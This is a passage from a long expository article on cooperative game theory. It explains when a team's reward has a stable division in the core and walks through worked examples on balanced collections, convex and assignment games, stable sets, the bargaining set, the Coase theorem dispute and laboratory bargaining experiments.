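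With three players there are six minimal collections: the grand coalition by itself, the three single players together, the three pairs together, and each of the three splits into a pair and a single player. With four players there are 42. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues note that every resulting condition is needed except the trivial one for the grand coalition, v(N) ≤ v(N). In the four-player game, only the weights in the table give more than 60, and no other minimal collection except the grand coalition gives more than 54. A test that skipped the collection in the table would therefore wrongly find that a stable division exists.

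Bludov and Zuev (2025) prove in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* that a minimal collection has only one possible set of weights and never contains more coalitions than there are players. If the core of a 20-player game is empty, we can therefore prove it using v(N) and the values of at most 20 of the more than one million possible coalitions. To prove that a division is in the core, however, we would have to show that none of those million coalitions blocks it.

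In the treasure example, the weights of ¼ cover all ten pairs, although a test for five people never needs more than five coalitions. *Balanced 2-subsets* (Bludov and Musin, 2023) classifies the minimal collections that contain only pairs. Each one divides the players into separate pairs, which have a weight of 1, and rings with an odd number of players, in which each pair of neighbors has a weight of ½. For the expedition, three people can form a ring and the other two a pair. The ring gives 1.5 pieces and the pair gives 1, so four coalitions are enough to show that the weighted total of 2.5 exceeds the whole team's 2.

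Suppose v(N) is just large enough for a stable division, so that it equals the highest total from any smaller coalitions. Every coalition in the collection that gives this total must then receive exactly its value, since giving any of them more would require more than v(N). Garcia-Segador and colleagues show that if the collection has as many coalitions as there are players, these equations determine every player's share, so the core contains a single division. If the four players had 62 to share, for example, (14, 16, 16, 16) would be the only stable division.

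### How fast the list grows

The mathematician Bezalel Peleg published a method in 1965 for building the list of minimal collections one player at a time. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues implemented it for up to seven players:

| Players | Coalitions | Minimal balanced collections |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 42 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,292 |
| 6 | 63 | 200,214 |
| 7 | 127 | 132,422,036 |

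Their computer took about four minutes to produce the list for six players and 63 hours for seven. Bludov and Zuev, and separately Garcia-Segador and colleagues, proved that the ratio of the number of minimal collections for n players to 2^(n² − n + 1)/n! approaches 1 as n grows. The formula is a poor estimate for small teams, giving about 1.7 billion for seven players, roughly 13 times the true number. Bludov and Zuev also give bounds that hold for every n, which put the number for eight players between 3.6 billion and 7.1 trillion.

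A stored list can still be useful because it depends only on the number of players, not on what the coalitions earn. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues tested 5,000 games with six players. Checking the list took 0.96 seconds for all the games, while solving a linear program for each one took 24.85 seconds. They chose games with non-empty cores, the hardest case for the list because every condition has to be checked. However, these times don't include generating the list. At these speeds, a team would have to test roughly 50,000 games to make up for the four minutes spent generating it.

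For a single game, the linear program is the better choice. With eight players it has only 255 inequalities, and most solvers return the optimal weights along with the payments. If the core is empty, those weights identify a set of coalitions whose claims cannot all be met.

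## Which kinds of team always have a stable division

Some teams can skip the linear program, because the way they earn their reward guarantees a non-empty core. In most of these cases the proof also gives a simple rule for finding a core division.

### Newcomers who add more to larger groups

In Grabisch's example of three cities connecting to a power plant, city 3 saves nothing by itself. It adds 100 to what city 1 can save, 120 to what city 2 can save, and 130 to what the two can save together. Cities 1 and 2 likewise never add less when they join a larger group. Games in which this holds for every player are called convex. The formal condition, as given by Raghavan and Sudhölter, in *On Assignment Games*, is

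v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) for every two coalitions S and T.

If S and T have no member in common, the last term is zero and the condition is the same as superadditivity.

In a convex game, the division is stable if the players join one at a time, in any order, and each takes what they add on joining. If the cities join in the order 1, 2, 3, they get 0, 90 and 130. Cities 1 and 2 together receive exactly the 90 they could save as a pair, and the other two pairs receive more than they could save. To see why this works, take any coalition S and let its members join in the same order without the outsiders. Each member joins the same group as before or a smaller one, so it adds no more than it did before. These amounts add up to v(S), so S receives at least v(S) in the original division.

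The Shapley value is the average of these divisions over all joining orders, so in a convex game it is in the core too. For the cities it is (65, 75, 80). The three-firm game with v(AB) = 90, where A and B blocked the Shapley value, is not convex, since C adds 80 to A alone but only 30 to A and B together. It still has a core division, so a game need not be convex to have a stable division. Teams whose members can partly replace one another usually fail the convexity condition.

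The cities would have a stable division even without convexity, because of how their network is built. Suppose a line from the plant costs 100 to city 1, 140 to city 2 and 130 to city 3. A line costs 50 between cities 1 and 2, 30 between cities 1 and 3, and 20 between cities 2 and 3. These costs produce the savings in the example. The cheapest network, called a minimum-cost spanning tree, costs 150 and runs from the plant to city 1, then to city 3, then to city 2. If each city pays for the line that brings its power, city 1 pays 100, city 3 pays 30 and city 2 pays 20.

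This rule gives a core division in every game of this kind. Suppose some group of cities could build its own network for less than its members pay. That network, together with the lines the other cities pay for, would supply every city, because following those lines from any outsider towards the plant leads to either the plant or a member of the group. But the combined network would cost less than the cheapest possible one, which is impossible.

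### Dividing a reward by means of prices

Shapley and Shubik introduced assignment games as models of markets in which each seller has one house and each buyer wants one. A pair earns the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, or zero if that difference is negative. A larger coalition earns the highest total it can get by matching its buyers with its sellers.

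Suppose seller 1 would accept at least 10 for the first house and seller 2 at least 12 for the second. Buyer 1 would pay up to 18 for the first house and 17 for the second, and buyer 2 would pay up to 16 for either. The best arrangement gives the first house to buyer 1 and the second to buyer 2, for a total gain of 8 + 4 = 12. If both houses sell for 14, seller 1 and buyer 1 gain 4 each, and seller 2 and buyer 2 gain 2 each. Neither buyer would gain by switching houses at these prices, so no coalition blocks the division.

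Other prices work too. The first house cannot be cheaper than the second, or buyer 2 would want it instead. It can cost at most 1 more than the second, or buyer 1 would prefer the second house. Within these limits, the second house can sell for anything from 12 to 16. Prices of 12 and 12 are the best stable outcome for both buyers, and prices of 17 and 16 are the best for both sellers. Every assignment game has a core division that is best for all the sellers at once and another that is best for all the buyers.

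The duality theorem guarantees that such prices always exist. Finding the best matches is a linear program if we allow a seller to trade half a house with each of two buyers. In a two-sided market, these fractional trades never earn more than the best whole trades. The dual program finds the payments with the smallest total that give every buyer–seller pair at least what it could earn, and that total therefore equals v(N). Raghavan and Sudhölter report Shapley and Shubik's result that the core consists of exactly these optimal payments. Convexity explains little of this, because when there are as many buyers as sellers, an assignment game is convex only if the players can be paired off so that nobody could trade profitably outside their own pair.

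Linear production games apply the same idea to teams that pool resources. Each player owns some materials or labor, and a coalition earns as much as it can from products made with its members' combined resources. Doubling the inputs doubles the output, and a coalition can make fractions of a product. Guillermo Owen showed in 1975 that these games always have a non-empty core.

For example, a stool takes one plank and one hour to make and sells for 5, while a chair takes one plank and two hours and sells for 8. Workshop A has 8 planks and 2 hours, B has 2 planks and 4 hours, and C has 8 hours but no planks. Together they can earn at most 62, by making 6 stools and 4 chairs. The dual problem is to find the prices for planks and hours that minimize the total value of the workshops' stock, provided no product sells for more than its inputs are worth. The solution is 2 per plank and 3 per hour.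 Paying the workshops for their stock at these prices gives A 22, B 16 and C 24, which adds up to 62.

No coalition can gain by leaving, because its products would sell for no more than its inputs are worth at these prices. For example, A and C could make 6 stools and 2 chairs and earn 46, which is what they already get.

### When only whole teams count

Linear production games are guaranteed a stable division only if output can be fractional. Suppose three people have one hour each, and a job takes two hours and pays 1. If they could do half a job for half the pay, they would earn 1.5 together, and payments of 0.5 each would be stable. But if the client pays only for finished jobs, the game is the same as Grabisch's three-player majority vote, and the core is empty.

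Larger pairing problems can fail in the same way, as the treasure expedition did with an odd number of people. The failure comes from rings with an odd number of members, in which any two neighbors can do a job but someone is always left over. Assignment games have no such rings, because every ring in a two-sided market alternates between buyers and sellers and so has an even number of members.

An odd ring does not always make the core empty. Suppose there are two groups of three people, and any two people in the same group can do a job together. Suppose also that one person from each group can work with the other. That pair can do one job, and the two people left in each group can do another, making three jobs for six people. Paying each person 0.5 is stable. The core is empty exactly when part-time teams could earn more than the best set of whole teams.

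In *Matroid Packing Games*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study a broad class of problems in which this comparison determines whether the core is empty. The players are resources, and a coalition earns 1 for each complete set it can assemble without using any resource twice. The complete sets, called bases, must form a matroid, which roughly means that one can turn any base into any other by swapping one resource at a time. A division without negative payments is in the core exactly when every base receives at least 1. By duality, the smallest total payment that achieves this equals the largest number of bases that could be assembled if resources could divide their time between bases. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when letting resources divide their time does not increase the number of bases that can be assembled.

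One application is to communication networks, where each player owns a link between two towns and a coalition earns 1 for every separate network it can build that connects all the towns. With three towns and one link between each pair, any two links connect all the towns. The three links can form only one network, but they could form 1.5 if links could split their time between networks, so the core is empty. Four towns have six such links, which can form two separate networks of three links each. Paying each link's owner 1/3 distributes the full reward of 2 and gives the owners of every three-link network exactly 1, so this division is stable.

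Ownership can also matter, as flow games show. Suppose three roads lead from a factory to a river and two bridges cross the river to a port. Each road and bridge has a different owner and can carry one truckload a day. Each truckload that reaches the port earns 1, and only two can get through per day. A minimum cut is a smallest set of connections whose removal would stop all traffic, which here is the two bridges. Paying each bridge owner 1 and the road owners nothing is stable, because a coalition needs a bridge for each truckload it delivers and so can't earn more than its members are already paid.

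Ehud Kalai and Eitan Zemel proved that the core is never empty when players own every connection, according to *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026). The core can be empty if some connections are public, meaning that anyone may use them for free. If the bridges are public, the three road owners have 2 to share, but each could earn 1 by delivering a truckload alone. They would need 3, so the core is empty. With only two roads, the roads would also be a minimum cut, and paying each road owner 1 would be stable. When every connection carries one unit, the core is non-empty exactly when some minimum cut contains no public connection. Otherwise, part of the reward would have to go to a connection that nobody on the team owns.

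### Players the team cannot do without

In many voting problems, a coalition either wins the whole prize, worth 1, or gets 0. Suppose also that the grand coalition wins and that adding a member never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Then the core is non-empty exactly when there is a veto player, a player without whom no coalition can win. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) describes this result as folklore.

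To prove it, suppose that nobody has a veto. The players other than player 1 can then win on their own, so a stable division must give them the whole prize and player 1 nothing. The same argument gives every other player nothing, which is impossible because someone has to receive the prize. If there are veto players, any division of the prize among them is stable, because every winning coalition includes all of them and so already receives the whole prize. A player without a veto gets nothing in any core division, because the others can win without that player.

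Three parties with 3, 2 and 2 votes show how much depends on the voting rule:

| Votes needed | Winning coalitions | Veto players | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any two parties, or all three | None | Empty |
| 5 | The largest party with at least one other | The largest party | The largest party gets everything |
| 6 or 7 | All three parties | All three | Every division without negative payments |

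If everyone has one vote, only a unanimity rule gives anyone a veto, so even a committee of nine that needs eight votes has an empty core.

An indispensable player can also stabilize a team whose reward varies in size. In an energy community, households and firms share the power they produce, and a company called an aggregator manages the exchanges. In *Least cores in energy community games*, Bigi, Fioriti and colleagues (2025) model a community in which nobody can earn anything extra without the aggregator. If joining is free, adding members never reduces what a coalition can earn. Giving the whole gain to the aggregator is then always stable, because a coalition that includes the aggregator already receives at least as much as it could earn alone, and a coalition without it could earn nothing extra.

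With admission fees, however, the core can be empty. It is non-empty exactly when no smaller coalition that includes the aggregator could earn more than the full community. In one example, two producers can share up to 4 and 6 units of energy, and two consumers can use up to 2 and 7. Each shared unit earns 1, so the community earns 9 before fees. With a fee of 1 for each producer and consumer, it keeps 5, and no smaller coalition can earn more than 4. The core is therefore non-empty, even though the game is not superadditive. If the fee rose to 2, the community would keep only 1. The aggregator, the larger producer and the larger consumer could earn 2 by themselves, because leaving out the other two would save 4 in fees and lose only 3 in earnings from shared energy. The core would then be empty.

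Bigi and colleagues call the division that gives everything to the aggregator "extremely unfair" and point out that it gives households no reason to join. Better stable divisions often exist. In another of their examples, without fees, the producers can share 4 and 7 units and the consumers can use 4 and 6, so the community earns 10. Paying all five participants 2 each is stable. If the producers and consumers got 2.5 each and the aggregator got nothing, the division would be unstable, because the aggregator, the larger producer and the larger consumer would together receive 5 but could earn 6 by themselves.

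### Groups that can form only along a tree

The original three-firm game has an empty core because any pair of firms can leave. Suppose instead that B and C need A to coordinate them, so they earn nothing as a pair, while the other values stay the same. The division (80, 40, 0) is then stable. A and B get 120, more than they could earn as a pair, and A and C get 80, exactly what they could earn as a pair.

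The economist Roger Myerson proposed modeling such restrictions with a network in which a coalition can form only if its members are connected without going through outsiders. Here the network is a line, B–A–C. *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* (Bousquet, Li and Vetta, 2018) cites the general result that all superadditive games on a network have a non-empty core exactly when the network has no loops. A connected network without loops is called a tree.

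To find a core division on a tree, we first choose any player as the root. Each player's branch consists of that player and everyone whose path to the root passes through them. Each player gets the value of their branch minus the values of the smaller branches directly below them. With B as the root, C's branch contains only C and is worth 0, so C gets 0. A's branch contains A and C and is worth 80, so A gets 80 − 0 = 80. B's branch contains all three firms and is worth 120, so B gets 120 − 80 = 40.

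If we add up the payments to the members of any connected coalition S, most of the branch values cancel. This leaves the value of the branch headed by the member of S closest to the root, minus the values of the branches that hang below S. By superadditivity, the whole branch earns at least as much together as S and those lower branches would earn separately, so the members of S receive at least v(S) in total.

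A stable division is no longer guaranteed if the network contains a loop. For example, the players around a loop might form three neighboring blocks, with a coalition earning 1 if it contains at least two whole blocks and 0 otherwise. Any two blocks are connected, so each pair would have to receive the full 1, as in a three-player majority game, but the whole team earns only 1. This conflict cannot arise on a tree, because connected coalitions that all overlap one another must have a member in common. Particular games on networks with loops may still have stable divisions, and if the network is close to a tree, there is a limit on how large a subsidy the team could need.

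The restriction has to reflect what groups can do. If B and C normally communicate through A but could call each other directly, the network has a loop and the original problem returns.

### The glove market

Even in a kind of game that always has a core, every core division may be very unequal. The standard example is the glove market, which works like the market for left and right shoes. Each buyer wants one unit, each seller has one, and each trade creates a gain of 1. With three buyers and three sellers, any price from 0 to 1 is stable if everyone trades at it. If a fourth seller joins, the only core division gives each buyer 1 and each seller nothing, as with the spare right shoe.

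Critics have long objected that one additional person should not make so much difference. An extra person matters less under other rules for dividing the gain. Raghavan and Sudhölter discuss the modiclus, which compares how well coalitions do relative to one another and always gives the two sides of the market equal totals. With three buyers and four sellers, each buyer would get 1/2 and each seller 3/8. But a buyer and a seller would then have only 7/8 between them, when they could earn 1 by trading with each other.

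The sudden change also depends on the fourth seller being a perfect substitute for the others. If a trade with that seller created a gain of only 0.8, each buyer could demand at least 0.8, but the other sellers could each keep up to 0.2. A seller whose product was worth nothing to the buyers would not change the core payments.

Sellers might also try to avoid the extreme outcome by agreeing not to undercut one another. Such an agreement does not change the core, because sellers cannot earn anything without buyers. In *An experiment on a core controversy*, Yan, Friedman and Munro (2016) tested the example in a laboratory under several sets of trading rules, some of which made collusion easier. Successful collusion was fairly rare and became rarer over time. The side with fewer people usually received a disproportionate share of the gain, as the core predicts, but not all of it.

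*Decentralized Matching with Transfers* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found much weaker support for the core when people bargained directly. Participants could offer anyone on the other side any division of the pair's gain, and could leave a provisional match for a better one. Some markets had three people on each side. Others had a fourth person on one side, identical to that side's weakest member. In those markets, the core gives nothing to either of the two identical people, even though one of them finds a partner.

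The researchers called an outcome stable if the matches produced the highest possible total and no pair could do better by matching with each other. They first ran the markets with a limit of about three minutes, then ran them again with new participants and let bargaining continue until offers stopped:

| Type of market | Stable outcomes, time limit | Stable outcomes, no time limit |
|---|---|---|
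| Three against three, equal splits in the core (two markets) | 76% and 54% | 86% and 74% |
| Three against three, equal splits not in the core (two markets) | 7% and 5% | 16% and 2% |
| Three against four (four markets) | 0% in each | 0% to 4% |

The numbers are low partly because the test is strict, since an outcome is unstable if even one pair could gain slightly. But in many of the three-against-four markets, where the total gain was at most 200 units, some pair could have gained more than 10. With the time limit, the two identical players often earned about as much when matched as the corresponding player did in the market without a competitor.

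Fairness could explain some of this, since people reached stable outcomes far more often when the core allowed each pair to split its gain equally. He and colleagues find that a model in which people dislike inequality cannot explain the results by itself, because it predicts a single outcome in the uneven markets, where participants' payoffs varied widely. They propose a bargaining model in which the two competitors may avoid undercutting each other because each expects that doing so would start a contest that leaves both with almost nothing.

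## Why an empty core threatens a team

In the original three-firm game, which has no stable division, the three pairs' excesses add up to 10 no matter how the firms divide the 120. Moving money between the firms shifts the excess from one pair to another but cannot remove it.

### A cycle of offers

As before, A and B reject the equal split and take 50 each. C then wins A over by offering it 60 of their 80. That leaves B with nothing, so it offers C 25 of their 70 and keeps 45. A has now lost its partner, so it offers B half of 100, and B accepts because 50 is more than 45. The firms are back where they were after the first step.

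| Working together | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| A and C | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| B and C | 0 | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Average | 36.7 | 31.7 | 15 | 83.3 |

In *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, Shinoda and Funaki (2025) use the first of these offers to question the common assumption that everyone will work together whenever a game is superadditive. They predicted that the full team would form less often when the core is empty, and tested this in a laboratory.

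If each deal in the cycle lasted equally long, the firms would together earn 83.3 on average, far less than the 120 available. Every firm would prefer (48, 44, 28) to its average from the cycle. But under that division A and B would receive 92 together, and they could earn 100 on their own, so the cycle could begin again.

### From a blocked division to a broken team

A team can stay together even if every division has a pair that blocks it. The cycle occurs only if firms lose little by leaving, can replace one deal with another whenever they like, and look only one move ahead.

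A pair may stay on the team if it would lose more by leaving than it would gain. A and B together gain 20 by rejecting the equal split, but at (53⅓, 43⅓, 23⅓) each pair could gain only 3⅓. A pair that would lose a few weeks' work by leaving might stay rather than leave for so little.

The cycle requires that A can drop B as soon as C offers more. If all contracts are binding, the cycle cannot occur, and the outcome depends on the order of signing. If all three firms sign the equal split first, A and B cannot leave. If A and B sign first, C cannot split them, but the two of them can still agree to admit C, which would raise the total by 20. They might end up at (55, 55, 10). The full team then forms even though the core is empty, but C gets a smaller share because it joined last. The firms lose the extra 20 only if the talks with C fail.

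Foresight can also hold a team together. B gains 10 by leaving the equal split with A, but loses everything if A then accepts C's offer. *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core* (Platt, 2008) shows how such a danger can protect a division that some coalition blocks. In its example, player 1 and either partner could get up to 2 each as a pair, while players 2 and 3 could get up to 3 each. All three have 6 to share, with at most 4 for any one player, and the current division is (1, 4, 1). Players 1 and 3 would both gain by leaving together, but player 2 would be left with nothing.

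The players make one proposal each, in order, and a coalition forms only if all its members propose it. If player 1 proposes leaving with player 3, player 2 can respond by offering player 3 a payoff of 3. Player 3 would accept, leaving player 1 with nothing. Player 1 foresees this and doesn't propose leaving, so (1, 4, 1) survives, even though this game has a nonempty core containing (0, 3, 3). Player 2, whom Platt calls a spoiler, has to hear about the plan in time to make a better offer, so (1, 4, 1) loses this protection if players 1 and 3 can make their deal in secret.

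However, players who look ahead do not always form the full team. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games* (Moldovanu, 1992) studies coalition formation without side payments. It looks for outcomes that survive joint changes of plan, counting only changes that would themselves survive further changes. If the game is balanced, the full team forms and its payoffs are in the core, except when players are indifferent. If the core is empty, only a pair can form. The conclusion therefore depends on which later moves the players expect, and game theorists describe those expectations in several ways.

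### Stable sets as conventions

The stable sets of von Neumann and Morgenstern can exist even when the core is empty. We can find one in the three-firm game by starting with (55, 45, 25), the payments that would satisfy every pair if the firms had 125. At these payments, each firm gets the same amount with either partner. A, for example, gets 55 whether it works with B or with C. Because only 120 is available, at least one firm must get less than this. If one firm bears the whole shortfall of 5, the payments are (50, 45, 25), (55, 40, 25) or (55, 45, 20).

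None of these three divisions dominates another, because only one firm gains from a switch between any two of them. Together they dominate every division that gives two firms less than their amounts in (55, 45, 25), since those two could leave and take the full amounts. In the remaining divisions, such as (60, 50, 10), two firms get at least those amounts and the third gets more than 5 below its amount. To complete the stable set, we add a line of such divisions for each firm, running from the division where it is 5 short to one where it gets nothing. As that firm's share falls along its line, neither of the other two firms loses.

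A and B can still block a division in this set. For example, they could reject (50, 45, 25) and move to (52, 48, 20). But A and C could then overturn that with (55, 40, 25), which is back in the set. Chander (2015), in *An Infinitely Farsighted Stable Set*, describes a stable set as a "standard of behavior", meaning a collection of conventional outcomes that people use to judge new proposals.

One game can have many such conventions. Another stable set for the three firms contains every division that pays C exactly 20, from (100, 0, 20) to (0, 100, 20), along with a line of divisions that pay C 10 or less. The theory permits both sets, so it is little help in predicting how much A or B will earn. William Lucas showed in 1968 that some games have no stable set. In *Characterization of TU games with stable cores by nested balancedness*, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2020) cite the game theorist Robert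 Aumann's complaint that there is "no theory, no tools, certainly no algorithms" for finding stable sets.

### Objections and counter-objections

In the early 1960s Aumann, Michael Maschler and Morton Davis proposed a different test, called the bargaining set. Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019), in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set*, explain it as a dispute between two players. Player i objects to player j by naming a coalition without j in which i would get more and no other member would get less. Player j can counter with a coalition without i if every member gets at least their current share and any member i tried to recruit gets at least what i offered. The bargaining set consists of the divisions in which every objection can be countered.

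The equal split of 120 fails this test. A can object to C by proposing to share 100 equally with B. To counter, C would have to give B at least 50 and keep at least 40, but B and C can earn only 70 together.

At (53⅓, 43⅓, 23⅓), by contrast, if A proposes to take 54 and give B 46, C can match the offer to B and keep 24, slightly more than its current share. A rival can answer every other objection in the same way, because all three pairs have the same excess. If one pair had a larger excess than another, a firm in that pair could make the shared partner an offer that its rival could not match without giving up some of its own share. No other division of 120 passes this test, so the bargaining set contains only this one.

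Davis, Maschler and Bezalel Peleg proved that the bargaining set always contains at least one division of the full team's value, but the set does not show whether the full team will form. If A and B work as a pair and share their 100 as (55, 45), that division also passes the bargaining set's test. A could threaten to leave for C and take 56, leaving C 24, but B could offer C 25 and still keep 45. Iñarra and colleagues conclude that players can cooperate in a game with an empty core because a counter-offer may stop each proposed improvement. Whether a counter-offer stops A in practice depends on whether A considers C's possible reply before making its threat.

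### Looking more than one move ahead

The economist John Harsanyi objected to stable sets, arguing that players should care about where a series of moves ends. In his version, one division beats another if a chain of moves leads from the second to the first and everyone who moves prefers the final outcome to their position when they move. A player may therefore accept a temporary loss.

This change makes far too many divisions stable when the core is empty. Chander proves that any division that pays every player more than they could earn alone is then a stable set by itself. In the three-firm game, the equal split qualifies, and so does (118, 1, 1). The chains of moves behind this result can be strange. In one that leads from (50, 50, 20) to the equal split, C first gives up its 20 in the hope of getting 40 later. Another move leaves A and B with nothing, and they then choose (40, 40, 40),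 even though they could take 100 for themselves. The largest consistent set, a more cautious farsighted theory by Michael Chwe, also includes all of these divisions.

Chander's alternative considers only credible deviations. A deviation is credible if no other credible deviation dominates it, which applies the idea of a stable set to deviations. For a three-player superadditive game with an empty core, the farsighted stable set then contains every division in which at least two players receive at least their amounts in (55, 45, 25). Chander compares this to musical chairs, with three players competing for two places. Two players rush to form a pair, then bring in the third to earn the additional money.

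The set includes (55, 45, 20) and (60, 50, 10) but excludes (53⅓, 43⅓, 23⅓), the only division of 120 that the bargaining set allows. The two sets differ in how they treat a move by A and B from that division to (55, 45, 20). C could respond by offering A 56 and keeping 24. But B could then offer C 25 and keep 45, so A cannot count on the extra money. Chander therefore treats the move by A and B as credible. Under the bargaining set, C's immediate counteroffer is enough to defeat the move.

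Both theories allow the full team to survive, which supports Chander's claim that an empty core is not enough to make the team unstable. But neither theory gives the firms an uncontested way to share the money. Chander's existence proof for games with empty cores covers only three players, and the paper leaves the question open for larger games.

### Whether bargaining reaches a core that exists

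The offers can cycle even when the core is not empty. Suppose v(AB) is 90, so that (50, 40, 30) is in the core. A and B might begin with (45, 45, 0). C could then win A over with (50, 0, 30), B could win C over with (0, 35, 35), and A could win B back with (45, 45, 0). But this cycle can end. At (50, 0, 30), A and C can admit B and give B 40 without reducing their own shares, and no coalition blocks the resulting division, (50, 40, 30). In the original game, admitting B for 40 at (60, 0, 20) gives (60, 40, 20), and B and C then have reason to leave.

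Kóczy and Lauwers (2002) prove in *The Coalition Structure Core is Accessible* that when the core is non-empty, some finite series of deviations leads from any starting point to an outcome that no coalition blocks. In their model, each deviating group forms its own team, and any team that loses no members stays as it was. The result also covers games in which the best arrangement is several separate teams.

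Even when the core is not empty, the players might never reach it. In Kóczy and Lauwers's example, any two of three players can earn 2, and all three can earn 6. The equal split, (2, 2, 2), is in the core, yet the players could keep switching between pairs in which each partner earns 1. Each switch raises the excluded player's payoff from 0 to 1 and leaves the new partner no worse off. Kóczy and Lauwers also discuss an earlier result by Jerry Green, in which a suitable process of successive counter-proposals reaches the core with probability 1. That result does not guarantee that a team will get there before it runs out of time or patience.

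The route can be short if deviating coalitions may also set the outsiders' pay. *Attraction of the core and the cohesion flow* (Laplace Mermoud, 2025) cites a proof by Sylvain Béal, Éric Rémila and Philippe Solal that n − 1 steps are enough in a game with n players. For example, with v(AB) = 90, neither A nor B would accept a direct move from (55, 45, 20) to (50, 40, 30). But A and C could first move to (56, 40, 24), where both earn more. B and C could then move to (50, 40, 30), which raises C's pay and leaves B's the same.

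Laplace Mermoud also models a team that adjusts its payments continuously instead of breaking up. Each coalition with a positive excess pulls the payments in its own favor, with a force proportional to that excess. If A and B are jointly short, their pull raises the pay of each at one rate and lowers C's at twice that rate. Together, the coalitions' pulls move the payments in the direction that most quickly reduces the sum of the squared positive excesses. When the core is non-empty, the payments move towards it from any starting division.

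The same rule has a resting point in the original three-firm game, at (53⅓, 43⅓, 23⅓). There the three pairs pull equally hard and cancel one another out, so the payments stop changing even though every pair is still dissatisfied. For a team whose members complain and renegotiate but rarely leave, this may be a better picture than an endless cycle.

### What a core division does not protect against

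A division in the core removes one reason to leave, but members can still bargain over which core division to use. If the three firms have 126 to share and v(AB) is 90, both (56, 40, 30) and (50, 46, 30) are in the core. A and B can still argue over the difference of 6, and A might refuse to sign until B gives way. Neither could profit from leaving, but a long delay could cost the team more than 6. The core test also doesn't cover an offer from a fourth firm outside the game.

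Players with little to lose may also refuse to cooperate. In an example that Chander discusses, player 1 can earn 1 with either player 2 or player 3, who earn nothing without player 1. All three together also earn only 1, so the only division in the core gives everything to player 1. Players 2 and 3 could try to resist by agreeing that neither will work with player 1 without the other. One stable set contains the outcomes in which they divide whatever they win in a fixed ratio, even if they win the whole 1. Chander doubts they could take that much, because each has reason to undercut the other. In his own farsighted stable sets, one of them can receive a share while the other gets nothing.

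### The dispute over the Coase theorem

Economists have argued about empty cores mainly because of what they might mean for the Coase theorem. According to the theorem, people will reach an efficient outcome regardless of who starts with the legal rights, if bargaining is free and nothing else gets in the way. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen offered a counterexample in which smoke from two factories harms a laundry.

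Operating separately, the first factory earns $3,000 per period, the second earns $8,000 and the laundry earns $24,000. Together, the two factories can earn $15,000, the first factory and the laundry $31,000, and the second factory and the laundry $36,000. The best arrangement is for both factories to close, which lets the laundry earn $40,000.

*The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) describes two factories whose smoke costs a laundry $16,000. If the factories are liable, they close, because they can earn at most $15,000 to compensate the laundry. If they are not liable, the laundry has to pay them to close, and the core is empty. Any two of the businesses can gain $4,000 by cooperating, but all three together can gain only $5,000. Satisfying every pair would take $6,000. Aivazian and Callen concluded that the businesses would recontract endlessly, so the legal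 rule would affect the outcome even though bargaining was free.

Ronald Coase replied the same year. In a comment also titled *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, he accepted the arithmetic and followed the recontracting through six rounds, with each new pair splitting its gain equally. The individual deals kept changing, but each business's average earnings settled down:

| Arrangement | First factory | Second factory | Laundry | Total |
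|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operation | $3,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 | $35,000 |
| Average over repeated pair deals | $4,333 | $9,333 | $25,333 | $39,000 |
| Laundry pays both factories to close | $4,750 | $9,750 | $25,500 | $40,000 |

All three do better under the agreement in the last row than in the cycle, so Coase argued that they would have good reason to choose it. The agreement is still unstable, because the second factory and the laundry could gain $750 by leaving it together. Coase recognized this problem but objected that the example let the parties break their contracts at will, while real contracts can include penalties. If each factory owed the laundry $10,000 per period for reopening, and the laundry owed $20,000 to any factory it excluded from a new deal, nobody would gain by breaking the agreement.

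Penalties explain why a signed agreement would last, but not why all three businesses would sign it before two of them signed something else. Aivazian and Callen returned to this point in 2003, arguing that when the core is empty, any first agreement leaves some person or group with less than they could get. But if two businesses sign a binding agreement first, all three can still gain a total of $1,000 by making a three-way deal. Binding contracts could therefore plausibly lead to the efficient outcome Coase predicted, provided the parties can add to a contract by unanimous consent. How they divide the money would still depend on who signed first.

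Chander argues that a three-way agreement is possible without penalties, because a business that leaves for a quick gain may soon lose its new partner. Suppose the laundry leaves a three-way deal that pays it $25,000 for a deal with the second factory that pays it $26,000. If the two factories then pair up, the laundry is back to $24,000. But the prospect of such a loss does not protect every division. Payments of ($5,000, $10,000, $26,000) would exactly satisfy every pair. The division in the table gives each business less than these amounts, so it fails Chander's test. The division ($5,000, $10,000, $25,000) passes.

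Coase also objected to drawing detailed conclusions from a world where bargaining is free. Aivazian and Callen replied in 2003 that bargaining costs can make an empty core more likely. With three parties, this happens when a three-way deal costs more than one and a half times as much as a two-way deal. Suppose v(AB) is 90 in our three-firm game, each pair must pay 4 to negotiate, and all three together must pay 9. Their joint reward falls from 120 to 111, but they would now need 114 to satisfy every pair, so the core becomes empty. If every deal cost the same fixed amount, bargaining costs would make a stable division easier to find.

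Guzzini and Palestrini take into account the damage that breaking agreements does to a firm's reputation. If each breach raises the cost of the firm's next deal enough, leaving stops being worthwhile and the three-way agreement holds. They prove this only for Aivazian and Callen's example, and they do not show that the three parties will reach such an agreement.

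## What people and firms do when the core is empty

Shinoda and Funaki tested the original three-firm game on students at Waseda University in Tokyo, along with a variant in which A and C could earn 90 and B and C could earn 60. In 40 plays of the two games, all three players agreed only 5 times. A and B left C out 21 times, A and C left B out 11 times, and B and C left A out 3 times. Most of these players signed as a pair and stopped. The theory had left open whether they would do this, cycle from pair to pair, or compromise as a team of three.

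### Quick deals that leave someone out

In *An Experimental Implementation of the Core*, Leng ran a larger comparison with 630 students. In every game, three players had 150 points to share and nobody could earn anything alone. Only the values of the pairs differed. Giving every pair at least what it could earn on its own required 165 points in the two games with an empty core, exactly 150 in the games with a single core division, 135 in two other games and 90 in the last two. Each game ran for 30 rounds.

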